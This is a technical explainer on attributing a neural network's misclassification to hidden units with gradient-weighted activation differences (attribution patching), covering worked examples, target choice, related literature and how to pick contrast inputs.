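# Attributing a misclassification to hidden layers with gradient-weighted activation differences

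## The question and the concepts it needs

A gradient-weighted activation difference estimates how much one hidden unit of a neural network contributed to a wrong prediction. Computing it requires a failing input, x, which the network mislabels, and a contrast input, x′, which resembles x and which the network labels correctly. The two inputs are similar but receive different labels, so the network's computations on them must diverge somewhere between input and output. The question is which hidden units, and which layers of them, account for the difference in output.

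The number is the difference between the unit's outputs on x and x′, multiplied by how strongly the wrong answer's score depends on that unit. Some older tools used only the difference in output. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents a viewer for comparing activations. In its example, changing a single pixel in a cat image makes the network answer "dog". Sorting the neurons by their response to the altered image showed that it activated the network quite differently from most real dog images, although the label was the same. *NNrepair* (2021), a paper on repairing classifiers, describes a search for faulty neurons that starts from a pattern of activations associated with correct classification to a given label. Any neuron that departs from this pattern on the failing input is considered potentially faulty.

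A difference in activation alone is weak evidence. A unit may respond very differently to two images but barely influence the label, while a slight change in another unit can change the label. Weighting each difference by the gradient takes this influence into account. Much of the current work on the question concerns language models, where the technique is called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) poses the question in the same form. Two matched inputs differ in a controlled way, such as by a swapped name, and the researcher asks which components account for the change in output.

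### Units, layers and activations

A neural network classifier is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation, which the next layer takes as input. Hidden units are those between the input (such as the pixels of an image) and the output. The weights and biases are fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input, so we can compare two inputs by their activations.

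The most common nonlinear function in textbook networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It outputs the pre-activation when that is positive and zero otherwise. The course page *Neural Networks* gives an example in which four measurements of a flower, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0, 1.5), are the inputs to three hidden units. The first unit has weights 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 1.0 and bias 0.1, so its pre-activation is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. The other two pre-activations are −0.75 and 2.05. After ReLU, the activations are 1.6, 0 and 2.05. The second unit is inactive on this flower, and its activation would still be 0 if its pre-activation were −7.

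### Logits and softmax

The last layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are raw scores called logits. In the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, an example image has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the three exponentials, which gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the highest probability.

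Suppose the image actually shows a cat. Then the network has made an error, and the wrong-class score, the logit of the class it wrongly predicted, is 2.2. We want to explain this score. Logits suit this purpose better than probabilities because a unit's effect on a probability depends heavily on the probability's starting value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

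The wrong-class score also has a weakness, because it ignores the other logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter for the prediction. The network errs when the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest competing logit, is negative. Here the margin is 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2. Suppose a contrast image, also of a cat, has logits 3.0, 2.2 and 0.3, so the network classifies it correctly. The chicken logit is 2.2 on both images, and the error comes entirely from the cat logit being 2.0 lower on the misclassified image. Looking for what raised the wrong-class score would not explain this error, because that score did not rise.

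In such a case, we can explain the chicken logit minus the cat logit instead. The mathematics stays the same because it only requires a single output number. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it ignores components that raise both answers' logits together. They add that the difference can improve because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls, and they suggest checking the individual logits to see which happened.

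### Gradients and the first-order approximation

The gradient of the wrong-class score with respect to a hidden activation is the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes, when the other units in the same layer are held fixed and the later layers change in response. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes this gradient by working back from the score through the layers. It multiplies the slopes along each path from the unit to the score and adds up the products. The slope of a connection is its weight. The slope of a ReLU unit is 1 if its pre-activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the unit either passes the gradient through unchanged or blocks it.

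ReLU has a corner, and so no slope, at a pre-activation of exactly zero, a value that does occur in practice. The usual convention, which the Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* follows, is to use a slope of 0 there, on the grounds that an exact zero may never come up. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, varied this slope and saw considerable changes in the output of backpropagation about half of the time at 32-bit precision, the default. Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, avoid the problem because they have a slope everywhere.

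Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a gradient as the sensitivity of an output to small changes. The word "small" matters here. The first-order approximation takes the slope at one point and assumes that it holds all the way to another:

change in score ≈ slope × change in activation

A single unit is enough to show when this works. Let its activation be h, and let h feed one ReLU unit in the next layer with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. The wrong-class score is 3 times the activation of that later unit:

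score = 3 × max(h − 1, 0)

On the failing input, h = 3, so the score is 6. The slope at this point is 3, because the later unit is active and passes the gradient through. Suppose h = 2 on the contrast input. The score there is 3, so the true difference between the scores is 6 − 3 = 3. The activation difference is 3 − 2 = 1, and multiplying it by the slope gives an estimate of 3 × 1 = 3. The estimate is exact because the score is linear in h between h = 2 and h = 3.

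On another contrast input, h = 0.5, so the later unit receives a pre-activation of −0.5 and switches off. The score is 0 and the true difference is 6. The activation difference is now 2.5, so the estimate is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, which is 1.5 too high. The excess comes from the interval between h = 0.5 and h = 1, where h has no effect on the score but the approximation still applies a slope of 3. This gap between the true effect and the estimate is the linearisation error. The estimate can also be too low. The slope at h = 0.5 is 0, so using the gradient on the contrast input would give the unit an estimated contribution of 0.

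### Activation patching

To study a misclassification, one can change an activation and measure the effect on the output, instead of estimating that effect from the gradient. This method, called activation patching, replaces the activation in one run of the network with its value from another run.

1. Run the network on the contrast input x′ and store the activations.
2. Run it on the failing input x, but when the computation reaches the chosen unit, overwrite its activation with the stored value from x′.
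3. Let the later layers compute from the altered value, and record how far the wrong-class score has moved from its value in the ordinary run on x.
4. Repeat for the next unit.

In the one-unit example, replacing 3 with 0.5 lowers the score from 6 to 0, so the exact effect is a drop of 6. In Zhang and Wang's notation, a is the activation in the run under study, δ is the change the patch makes to it, and M is the output score as a function of that activation. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), which attribution patching approximates as the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ.

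Activation patching can also copy values from the failing run into the contrast run, and the result may differ. Patching correct values into the failing run tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while patching failing values into the contrast run tests whether the unit is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If the right answer requires both units A and B, and both have gone wrong, restoring only one doesn't fix the failing run, but corrupting either one breaks the contrast run. If either unit is enough, restoring one fixes the failing run, but corrupting only one doesn't break the contrast run. Activation patching therefore gives the exact effect only of swapping one unit in one direction, with everything else in that run as it was, and these single effects may not add up to the effect of swapping several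 units at once.

Each unit tested requires one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output). This is manageable for a classifier with a few hundred hidden units, so there is little reason to settle for an estimate, but it becomes an obstacle as networks grow. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) studied the Inception image network, which has 5,484 filters (groups of units that apply the same weights across an image). Even with each filter patched as a whole, testing them all takes 5,484 passes for one pair of images. In language models, each neuron is counted separately at each text position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the count at 2.7 billion for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022.

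The gradient-based estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the units. Kramár and colleagues therefore used it as a filter. They ranked the components by estimated effect, then patched them from largest to smallest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) still starts from the trade-off between N separate interventions per prompt and a single backward pass whose estimates can be far off.

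### Pixels or units, a score or a difference

The question about hidden units is easy to confuse with the more familiar question of which pixels influenced a prediction. Much of the literature on explaining image classifiers addresses the pixel question with saliency maps, which highlight the most influential regions of the picture. Zhang, Han and colleagues call this feature attribution and distinguish it from component attribution, which assigns scores to neurons, layers or other internal parts. The techniques overlap heavily, since both fields use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. But a saliency map might show that a bright patch in the corner of a photograph influenced the prediction without showing what the hidden units computed from it. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter in an early layer of Inception that highlights glare, and one in a later layer that highlights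 red regions. Both were influential for more than one image and across different labels. Findings like these are more useful for repairing a classifier, because a filter has weights that can be adjusted.

The other confusion is between explaining a score and explaining the difference between two scores. A common measure of a hidden unit's importance is its activation times the gradient, which needs only the failing input. It addresses why the wrong-class score is as high as it is. The method in this report replaces the activation with the activation difference, so it addresses why the score is higher on x than on x′. Three invented units show how much the two answers can differ. Each feeds the wrong-class score directly, so the score is a weighted sum of their activations and the approximation is exact.

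| Unit | Activation on x | Activation on x′ | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Gradient × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 8.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | −3 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| Sum | | | | 10.4 | 5.0 |

The score is 10.4 on the failing input and 5.4 on the contrast input. Unit A supplies most of the 10.4, but it contributes the same amount on the contrast input, which the network classifies correctly, so it cannot explain the error. Unit C counts against the wrong class, but its activation is nearly zero on the failing input, so gradient times activation gives it only a small negative score. Comparing the two inputs attributes 3.0 of the 5.0 increase in the score to unit C, the largest share of the three units.

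Real pairs behave the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country that Angela Merkel leads with one about the country that Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses the ones that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs, even though the answer depends on them.

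Explaining a single score can also be treated as a comparison, with a blank in place of x′. The difference formula reduces to gradient times activation when every contrast activation is zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues measured importance relative to a baseline input and suggested an all-black image for image networks. Their scores for the units of any one layer add up to the output on x minus the output on the baseline. The output on a black image is near zero, so this difference is almost the whole score. If the baseline is instead a correctly classified input that closely resembles x, most of what the two inputs share cancels out.

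## How the score is computed

Let h_j(x) be the activation of hidden unit j on the failing input, h_j(x′) its activation on the contrast input, and f_c the wrong-class score. The unit's gradient-weighted difference is

s_j = (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)) · ∂f_c/∂h_j

where the gradient comes from the run on x unless stated otherwise. Adding up s_j over all the units in one layer gives the layer total. Both numbers are in the same units as the logit, so a score of 0.8 means that, to first order, the unit's change between the two inputs raised the wrong-class score by 0.8.

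A unit's score is positive if the unit is more active on x than on x′ and its activity raises the wrong-class score, or if it is less active on x and its activity lowers that score. A negative score means that the unit's change in activation tended to lower the wrong-class score. A score of zero is ambiguous because it occurs both when the activation did not change and when the gradient is zero.

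The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on x′ and store every hidden activation.
2. Run it on x and store every hidden activation.
3. Backpropagate from the wrong-class score through the run on x, and store the gradient with respect to every hidden activation.
4. For each unit, subtract the two activations and multiply the difference by the gradient. Then add up the products layer by layer.

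Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the third step uses backpropagation in an unusual way. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the score uses gradients with respect to the activations. The software discards these by default, so the user has to set it to keep them.

Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes, however many units there are. In his example, GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 48 layers, patching each of the 1,200 attention heads (components that move information between words) at each position of a prompt of 100 word pieces would take 120,000 forward passes, so the gradient method is about 30,000 times faster. The gradient at x does not depend on x′, so it can be stored and reused, and comparing x with a second contrast input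 takes only one more forward pass.

### A worked network

A network with two inputs and five hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

- First hidden layer: u1 = ReLU(x1), u2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.2), u3 = ReLU(x2 − 0.8)
- Second hidden layer: v1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 0.5), v2 = ReLU(5·u3 − 0.5)
- Wrong-class score: 2·v1 − 2·v2
- Right-class score: 2·v2 + 0.5

The contrast input is x′ = (1, 1). For this input, u1 is 1, u2 is 0 because its pre-activation is −0.2, and u3 is 0.2. In the second layer, v1 = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and v2 = 5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The wrong-class score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the right-class score is 1.5, so the network gives the correct label.

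The failing input is x = (1.2, 0.6). In the first layer, u1 is 1.2 and u2 is 0.4, while u3 has a pre-activation of −0.2 and outputs 0. In the second layer, v1 = 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, and v2 has a pre-activation of −0.5 and outputs 0. The wrong-class score is 2.2 and the right-class score is 0.5, so the network gives the wrong label.

The second-layer units v1 and v2 feed the wrong-class score directly, so their gradients at x are their output weights, 2 and −2. Units u1 and u2 reach the score only through v1, which is active on x and passes the gradient through, so each has a gradient of 1 × 2 = 2. Unit u3 reaches the score only through v2, which is inactive on x and blocks the gradient, so its gradient is 0.

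| Unit | Activation on x′ | Activation on x | Difference | Gradient at x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| u2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| u3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| First-layer total | | | | | 1.2 |
| v1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| v2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Second-layer total | | | | | 2.2 |

The wrong-class score rose by 2.2 between the two inputs. The second-layer total matches this exactly, because the score is a weighted sum of v1 and v2. The first-layer total is 1.0 too low, because u3 contributes zero to it even though the fall in u3 switched v2 off. That zero describes only the slope at x. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes, for input features, between a derivative of zero at one point and the stronger condition that the function does not depend on the feature at all.

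The second layer shows both ways of getting a positive score. Unit v1 raises the output for the wrong class and became more active on x. Unit v2 lowers that output when it is active, and it became inactive on x, like unit C in the earlier table.

Scores can be summed within a layer but not across layers, as Nanda also notes. Adding the two layers' totals gives 3.4, which is more than the whole change in the score. The change of 0.6 in v1 is the sum of the changes in u1 and u2, so the 1.2 attributed to v1 double-counts the 0.4 and 0.8 attributed to u1 and u2.

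### Activations before or after the nonlinearity

The formula could also use pre-activations. Kramár and colleagues use the activation after the nonlinearity. They explain that this choice doesn't affect a direct intervention but improves the estimate, because the output is closer to linear in the activation than in the pre-activation.

In the worked network, using pre-activations instead of activations would change the scores of v2 and u2. The pre-activation of v2 falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Because v2 is inactive at x, the gradient with respect to its pre-activation is 0 there, so v2 would score 0 instead of 1.0 and the second-layer total would fall to 1.2. The score of u2 would be too high. Its pre-activation rises from −0.2 to 0.4, a change of 0.6, but only the 0.4 above zero reaches the next layer. Unit u2 would therefore score 1.2, although its output can account for only 0.8.

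### Taking the gradient at x or at x′

The gradients at x and x′ generally differ, and each corresponds to one direction of activation patching. With the gradient at x, s_j estimates how far the wrong-class score would drop if we copied the unit's value from the contrast run into the failing run. With the gradient at x′, it estimates how far the score would rise if we copied the failing value into the contrast run.

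In the worked network, the second-layer scores are the same whether the gradient is taken at x or x′, because the output weights do not depend on the input. In the first layer, only u3's score changes. At x′ both v1 and v2 are active, so the gradient for u3 is 5 × (−2) = −10 and its score is (−0.2) × (−10) = 2.0. Units u1 and u2 keep their scores of 0.4 and 0.8, so u3 moves from last place to first. The first-layer total is 3.2, which is 1.0 too high, whereas the gradient at x made it 1.0 too low.

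Published descriptions differ on which input supplies the gradient, and the labels "clean" and "corrupted" make it easy to confuse the two inputs. Nanda patches from a clean run into a corrupted one and takes the gradient on the corrupted run, adding that the method works the same way in the other direction. For a misclassification, x is naturally the corrupted input, so this is the gradient at x. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean run, but they define the clean input as the one on which the behaviour under study occurs. The clean input is therefore x if that behaviour is the error and x′ if it is the correct answer. It is safest to state which input supplies the gradient and omit the labels.

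The choice depends on which direction of patching the score is meant to estimate. Computing both versions takes one more backward pass. If they differ greatly, as they do for u3, the slope changed somewhere between the two inputs.

### Choosing the output to explain

The target can be any single number that the network's outputs determine. The wrong logit is the simplest choice, but it leaves out the change in the right-class score. In the worked network, the wrong-class score rose by 2.2 and the right-class score fell by 1.0. The wrong-minus-right difference, which is the margin with its sign reversed, includes both changes. It equals 2·v1 − 4·v2 − 0.5 and rose by 3.2, from −1.5 on x′ to 1.7 on x. With this target, v1 still scores 1.2, but v2 scores (−0.5) × (−4) = 2.0. This makes v2 the more important unit in the second layer, because its fall to zero both raised the wrong-class score and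 lowered the right-class score.

A unit's score for the logit difference is its score for the wrong logit minus its score for the right one. Two backward passes, one from each logit, therefore give all three sets of scores and show which logit each unit moved. Kramár and colleagues raise the drawback that, in language models, the logit difference depends on a particular alternative answer when several may be plausible. A classifier with a known true label mostly avoids this problem, although a third class may also have been close to winning.

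Probabilities are a worse target because softmax saturates. With two classes, the probability of the wrong class depends only on the wrong-minus-right difference d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

In the worked network, p rises from 0.18 on x′ to 0.85 on x, an increase of 0.66 before rounding. The slope of p with respect to d is p(1 − p), which is 0.13 at x. Multiplying the two second-layer scores by this slope gives 0.16 and 0.26, for a total of 0.42, about two thirds of the true increase. The scores would explain less of the increase if the network were more confident in its mistake. If the output weights and bias were all ten times larger, d would go from −15 to 17 and p from almost 0 to almost 1, but the slope at x would be so close to zero that the layer total would be about one millionth.

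With two classes, differentiating the probability shrinks every score for a given x by the same factor, so the ranking of the units doesn't change. The factor varies between inputs, so scores from different misclassified inputs aren't comparable, and an average over many errors would mostly reflect the low-certainty ones. The same problem arose in early work on pixels. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, recounts that gradients of probabilities shrank for high-certainty decisions, and that Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2014 to analyse the logits instead.

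Log-probabilities are an intermediate case. Nanda describes an answer's log-probability as nearly linear in its logit while the answer is very unlikely, and flat once the answer is nearly certain. When the model is confidently wrong, the log-probability of the right class is therefore a better choice than that of the wrong class, because it still changes steeply with its logit.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against using the KL divergence between the altered and original outputs as the target when measuring the effect of a change. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been altered, so every gradient is zero there and every unit would score zero, regardless of its effect on the output.

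### Signed and absolute sums

The layer total defined above adds the unit scores with their signs. If one unit scores 5 and another −5, the total is 0, which is the first-order estimate of how much the layer's change as a whole moved the wrong-class logit. Summing absolute values would give 10. That sum reflects how large the individual scores are, but it does not estimate the change in the logit, so it cannot be compared with the logit's actual rise.

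Absolute values are more useful for ranking units over many pairs of inputs. A unit that raises the wrong class by 1 on half of the errors and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average signed score of 0, so it would drop out of the ranking even though it affected every error. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues, following Syed and colleagues, take the absolute value for each pair before averaging. The ranking then doesn't show direction, so a unit near the top may have lowered the wrong class. For a single misclassification there is nothing to average, and discarding the sign only loses information.

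Differences in sign also make it harder to express scores as shares. In the second layer of the worked network, v1 accounts for 1.2 of 2.2, or 55%, and v2 for the other 45%. In the first layer, u2's share is 67% if we divide by the layer total and 36% if we divide by the true change in the score. When some scores are negative, the positive shares can add up to far more than 100%, and if the total is near zero, the percentages are meaningless. Reporting the scores in logits avoids these problems.

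### Combining the positions of a feature map

In a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of activations with one value for each position in the image. The formula gives a score for every filter at every position, often hundreds of thousands of numbers per layer. Adding the scores over positions gives one number per filter, and adding them over filters gives a heat map. If the scores keep their signs, both sets of sums add up to the same layer total. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, summed over the filters at each position but took absolute values first, because they wanted to know how much a position mattered, regardless of direction.

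Multiplying the gradient by the activation change at each position and then summing can give a different result from averaging the gradient over the positions before multiplying. For example, a filter might have two positions, with a gradient of 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and an activation change of 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Multiplying first gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct to first order because the activation changed only where it has no influence on the score. Averaging the gradient first gives 2 at both positions, so the filter's total is 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

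Grad-CAM averages the gradient first. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented the method in *Grad-CAM* to show which regions of a picture support a class. It takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each feature map of the last convolutional layer, averages it over the positions to get one weight per filter, and adds up the feature maps with these weights. A final ReLU removes the negative regions. For a heat map, averaging helps by smoothing out local variation in the gradient. The two orders of operation give the same result when the gradient is the same at every position, as in networks that average each feature map and pass the averages straight to the class scores.

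### A contrast of zero, and the missing bias terms

Grad-CAM uses no second input, so, like gradient times activation, it implicitly compares each activation with zero. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives the product of gradient and activation from this comparison. Setting an activation a to zero changes it by −a, so the first-order change in the output is −a times the gradient, and its absolute value measures the activation's importance.

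In the first layer of the worked network, gradient times activation gives u1 a score of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, u2 a score of 0.8 and u3 a score of 0, so u1 now ranks above u2. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared a score of this type with the activation and the gradient alone in VGG, an image network, fine-tuned on photographs of birds. Among the 10% of neurons with the lowest scores, the score followed the activation much more closely than the gradient. A unit may therefore score low only because it is inactive, as v2 is on x.

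Selvaraju and colleagues produce the "Counterfactual Explanations" in the Grad-CAM paper by reversing the sign of the gradient and keeping everything else the same. This highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in its answer. Despite the name, the method does not use a contrast input.

A contrast of zero also leaves a remainder. The three first-layer products add up to 3.2, but the wrong-class score on x is 2.2. The missing −1.0 comes from the bias of v1, which is −0.5 and enters the score with a gradient of 2. To recover a class score from the activations of one layer, we have to add the bias of every unit in the later layers, each multiplied by its own gradient. Grabska-Barwińska writes this decomposition out for every layer of a ReLU network, building on an earlier version by Srinivas and Fleuret that started from the pixels:

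f_c = (sum of gradient × activation in the layer) + (sum of gradient × bias in all later layers)

The bias terms can be large. For a photograph of a gazelle, Grabska-Barwińska found that the layer sums in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were far from the class score of 18.3, and negative in many layers. She then retrained the network with its biases forced to zero, and the sum in every layer matched the new class score of 20.2. But this barely improved the best heat maps, and she concluded that an exact decomposition was not essential for interpreting them.

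A real contrast input removes much of this problem. v1 has the same bias and gradient on x and x′, so the bias contributes −1.0 to both scores and cancels in the difference. In general, if every later ReLU unit is active on both inputs or inactive on both, the gradients on the two runs are equal, all the bias terms cancel, and the layer total is exactly f_c(x) − f_c(x′). In the worked network, the first layer's total falls short of this difference because v2 is active on only one of the two inputs.

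Another way to form the contrast is to compute gradient times activation separately on each input and subtract the results, which Grabska-Barwińska mentions in a footnote on baselines. Each product uses the gradient from its own run, so a unit whose activation did not change can still receive a score because its gradient did. The bias terms also no longer cancel. In the first layer, this version gives scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, which add up to 3.2. The change of −1.0 in the bias terms accounts for the difference from the true 2.2.

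### Where the formula came from

The formula has appeared several times, usually for purposes other than explaining errors. Figurnov and colleagues wanted to make image networks run faster by computing a layer at only some positions and filling in the others from their nearest neighbours. To choose the positions, they estimated how much the training loss would change if an activation changed. Their estimate was the gradient times the difference between the new value and the old one, with the new value then set to zero. Averaged over the training images, these scores helped speed up AlexNet and VGG-16 by a factor of two to four with a small loss of accuracy. The 2016 pruning work used gradient and activation together to decide which parts of a network to delete.

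Nanda took the replacement value from a second, matched input and introduced the name attribution patching in a write-up that Kramár and colleagues date to 2022. The work grew out of an unfinished project at the AI company Anthropic, and Nanda gives much of the credit to the team there. He presented the method as a fast way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. In 2023 Syed and colleagues applied the same product to the connections between components, using the change in what one component passes to another as the activation difference. They kept the highest-scoring connections as a candidate circuit. In 2024 Kramár and colleagues systematically studied the method on individual neurons and attention heads, citing both the pruning papers and Nanda as sources of the approximation.

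Researchers still use this product, often replacing the plain gradient with another multiplier. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons per model in five small language models, using two methods. One averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and the other replaces it with a relevance signal that distributes the output backwards layer by layer. Both multiply by the same activation difference, but their scores for whole components, such as attention heads, had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so the choice of multiplier has a large effect on which parts of a network appear responsible. The technique is also being applied to images again, in models that combine them with text. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution patching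 to locate the attention heads involved in particular tasks.

The version for misclassified inputs uses a correctly classified neighbour as x′ and the logit of the wrong class as the target. It has no agreed name or recognised originator. It is the same calculation as attribution patching, and researchers have published most findings about its accuracy under that name.

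## Choosing the contrast input

A gradient-weighted difference explains why the wrong-class score is higher on x than on x′, so changing x′ changes the score difference being explained. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an input variable may look important only because its value differs most from the chosen reference. A hidden unit may look important for the same reason. The worked network correctly classifies each of the three contrast inputs below. The failing input x is still (1.2, 0.6), and the gradient is evaluated at x.

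| Contrast input | u1 | u2 | u3 | First-layer total | v1 | v2 | True rise in score | Gate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3 |

Unit v2 accounts for most of the rise when the contrast is (1.2, 1.1), but for none of it when the contrast is (0.6, 0.6), because v2 is then inactive on both inputs. Both answers are correct, since the second-layer scores add up to the true rise in every row.

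The last column counts gate changes, which are ReLU units active on only one of the two inputs. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) writes the on/off states as a string of bits and counts the bits that differ. Each gate change marks a point between x and x′ where a slope changes, so a contrast input that moves the activations further usually brings more gate changes and a worse linear estimate. Distance is only a rough guide, though, because the input (0.6, 0.6) is the furthest of the three from x but has the fewest gate changes and the only exact first-layer total. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates the same effect with two regions of input space whose on/off patterns are more like each other than like the pattern of the region between them. Counting the gate changes directly is better, since the two forward passes already supply the states.

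### Clean originals and matched prompts

If someone made x by altering a correctly classified image, the original is the obvious contrast input. It differs from x only by the alteration, and every position lines up. The two images may have almost identical pixels, but the alteration changes the output enough to flip the label, so the activations can be close in early layers and far apart in late ones. However, the scores explain only the effect of the alteration. A unit that responds the same way to both images scores zero, even if it had already brought the original close to a wrong label.

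A toy network in *NNrepair* shows the favourable case. It has two layers of two ReLU units, and it classifies (0, 1) correctly but mislabels the altered input (0.6, 1). All four hidden units are active on both inputs. The wrong-class score, calculated from the weights, rises from 0.85 to 5.91. The units' attribution scores are 2.40 and 2.66 in the first layer and 2.66 and 2.40 in the second, so each layer's total matches the 5.06 rise in the wrong-class score.

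For text, the equivalent is a matched prompt with one word changed, like the Merkel and Biden prompts. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations before the changed word are identical in both runs. Changing something else about the prompt finds different units. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest translating the prompt into Italian, which finds the parts of the model that represent the prompt's language.

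Random noise is a less careful way to alter a prompt than swapping words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Patching the feed-forward layers showed a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject of the sentence, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped in a similar subject. On a second task, in the smaller GPT-2, the two methods picked out different attention heads, and one head that earlier work had found helpful appeared harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and suspect that noise pushes the activations outside their normal range and breaks the mechanism under study, though they call their evidence tentative.

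### Real neighbours and generated counterfactuals

Most misclassified photographs have no clean original. The simplest substitute is the nearest correctly classified example of the true class, with distance measured in pixels or hidden activations. Because this example is a real input, it produces activations that are normal for the network. However, its background, lighting and pose may differ from those of the misclassified photograph. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) note in *GANMEX* that the nearest training image is often far from the image being explained. On house-number photographs, using it as the reference drew the explanation towards the background.

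They generate the contrast image instead. The classifier must assign it to the target class, and it must look realistic and stay close to the original. Without the realism requirement, the closest image with the target label may not look like anything in the data, and the scores would then explain an artificial correction. Without the closeness requirement, a generator trained on coloured digits could change the colour, which had nothing to do with the label. For a misclassified digit, the generated image shows what a typical digit of the true class looks like according to the classifier.

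To compare references, Shih and colleagues pasted objects onto scenes and treated every combination of object and scene as a class. They divided the average pixel score in the part of the image that two classes shared by the average in the part that differed, so a lower ratio is better. When only the scene differed, the ratio was 2.44 with a blank reference, 1.25 with the nearest training image and 1.03 with the generated image. When only the object differed, the ratio was 0.71 with the blank, 0.85 with the nearest training image and 0.46 with the generated image. The generated image was best both times, but these are pixel scores, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden units. The method also needs enough images per class to train the generator, and the generator could introduce its own flaws.

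### Typical patterns and neutral references

A contrast can come from many inputs, as in NNrepair's pattern of correct activations. NNrepair records which ReLU units in one layer are on or off for a large number of inputs, then fits a decision tree that predicts the label from these states. Each path through the tree to a correct label gives a pattern, such as "unit 2 off, unit 3 on", which may leave most of the layer unspecified. For each label, the tool keeps the pattern with the highest support, meaning the one that the most inputs satisfy.

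For a misclassified input, the tool flags every unit whose state differs from the pattern of the true class. In the toy network, correctly classified inputs of class 0 have the second-layer pattern (off, on). The input (1.5, 2) belongs to class 0 but gives (on, on), so the tool flags the first unit. On networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, with 100 to 512 units in the chosen layer, the patterns matched an average of between 1,013 and 2,502 of about 6,000 inputs per label, and the tool flagged between 1 and 10 units.

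A pattern of this kind averages out the peculiarities of any one neighbour, but it ignores the size of each activation and its influence on the score. It also misses errors in which no unit switches on or off. For example, the altered input (0.6, 1) has the same on/off states as its correctly classified neighbour, so NNrepair had to repair the last layer instead. NNrepair's results also suggest caution about the flagged units. In a digit classifier whose training data an attacker had poisoned, repairs at the intermediate layer raised accuracy on the attacker's images by only 1.81 percentage points, from 10.38%, while repairs at the last layer raised it by 45.56 points.

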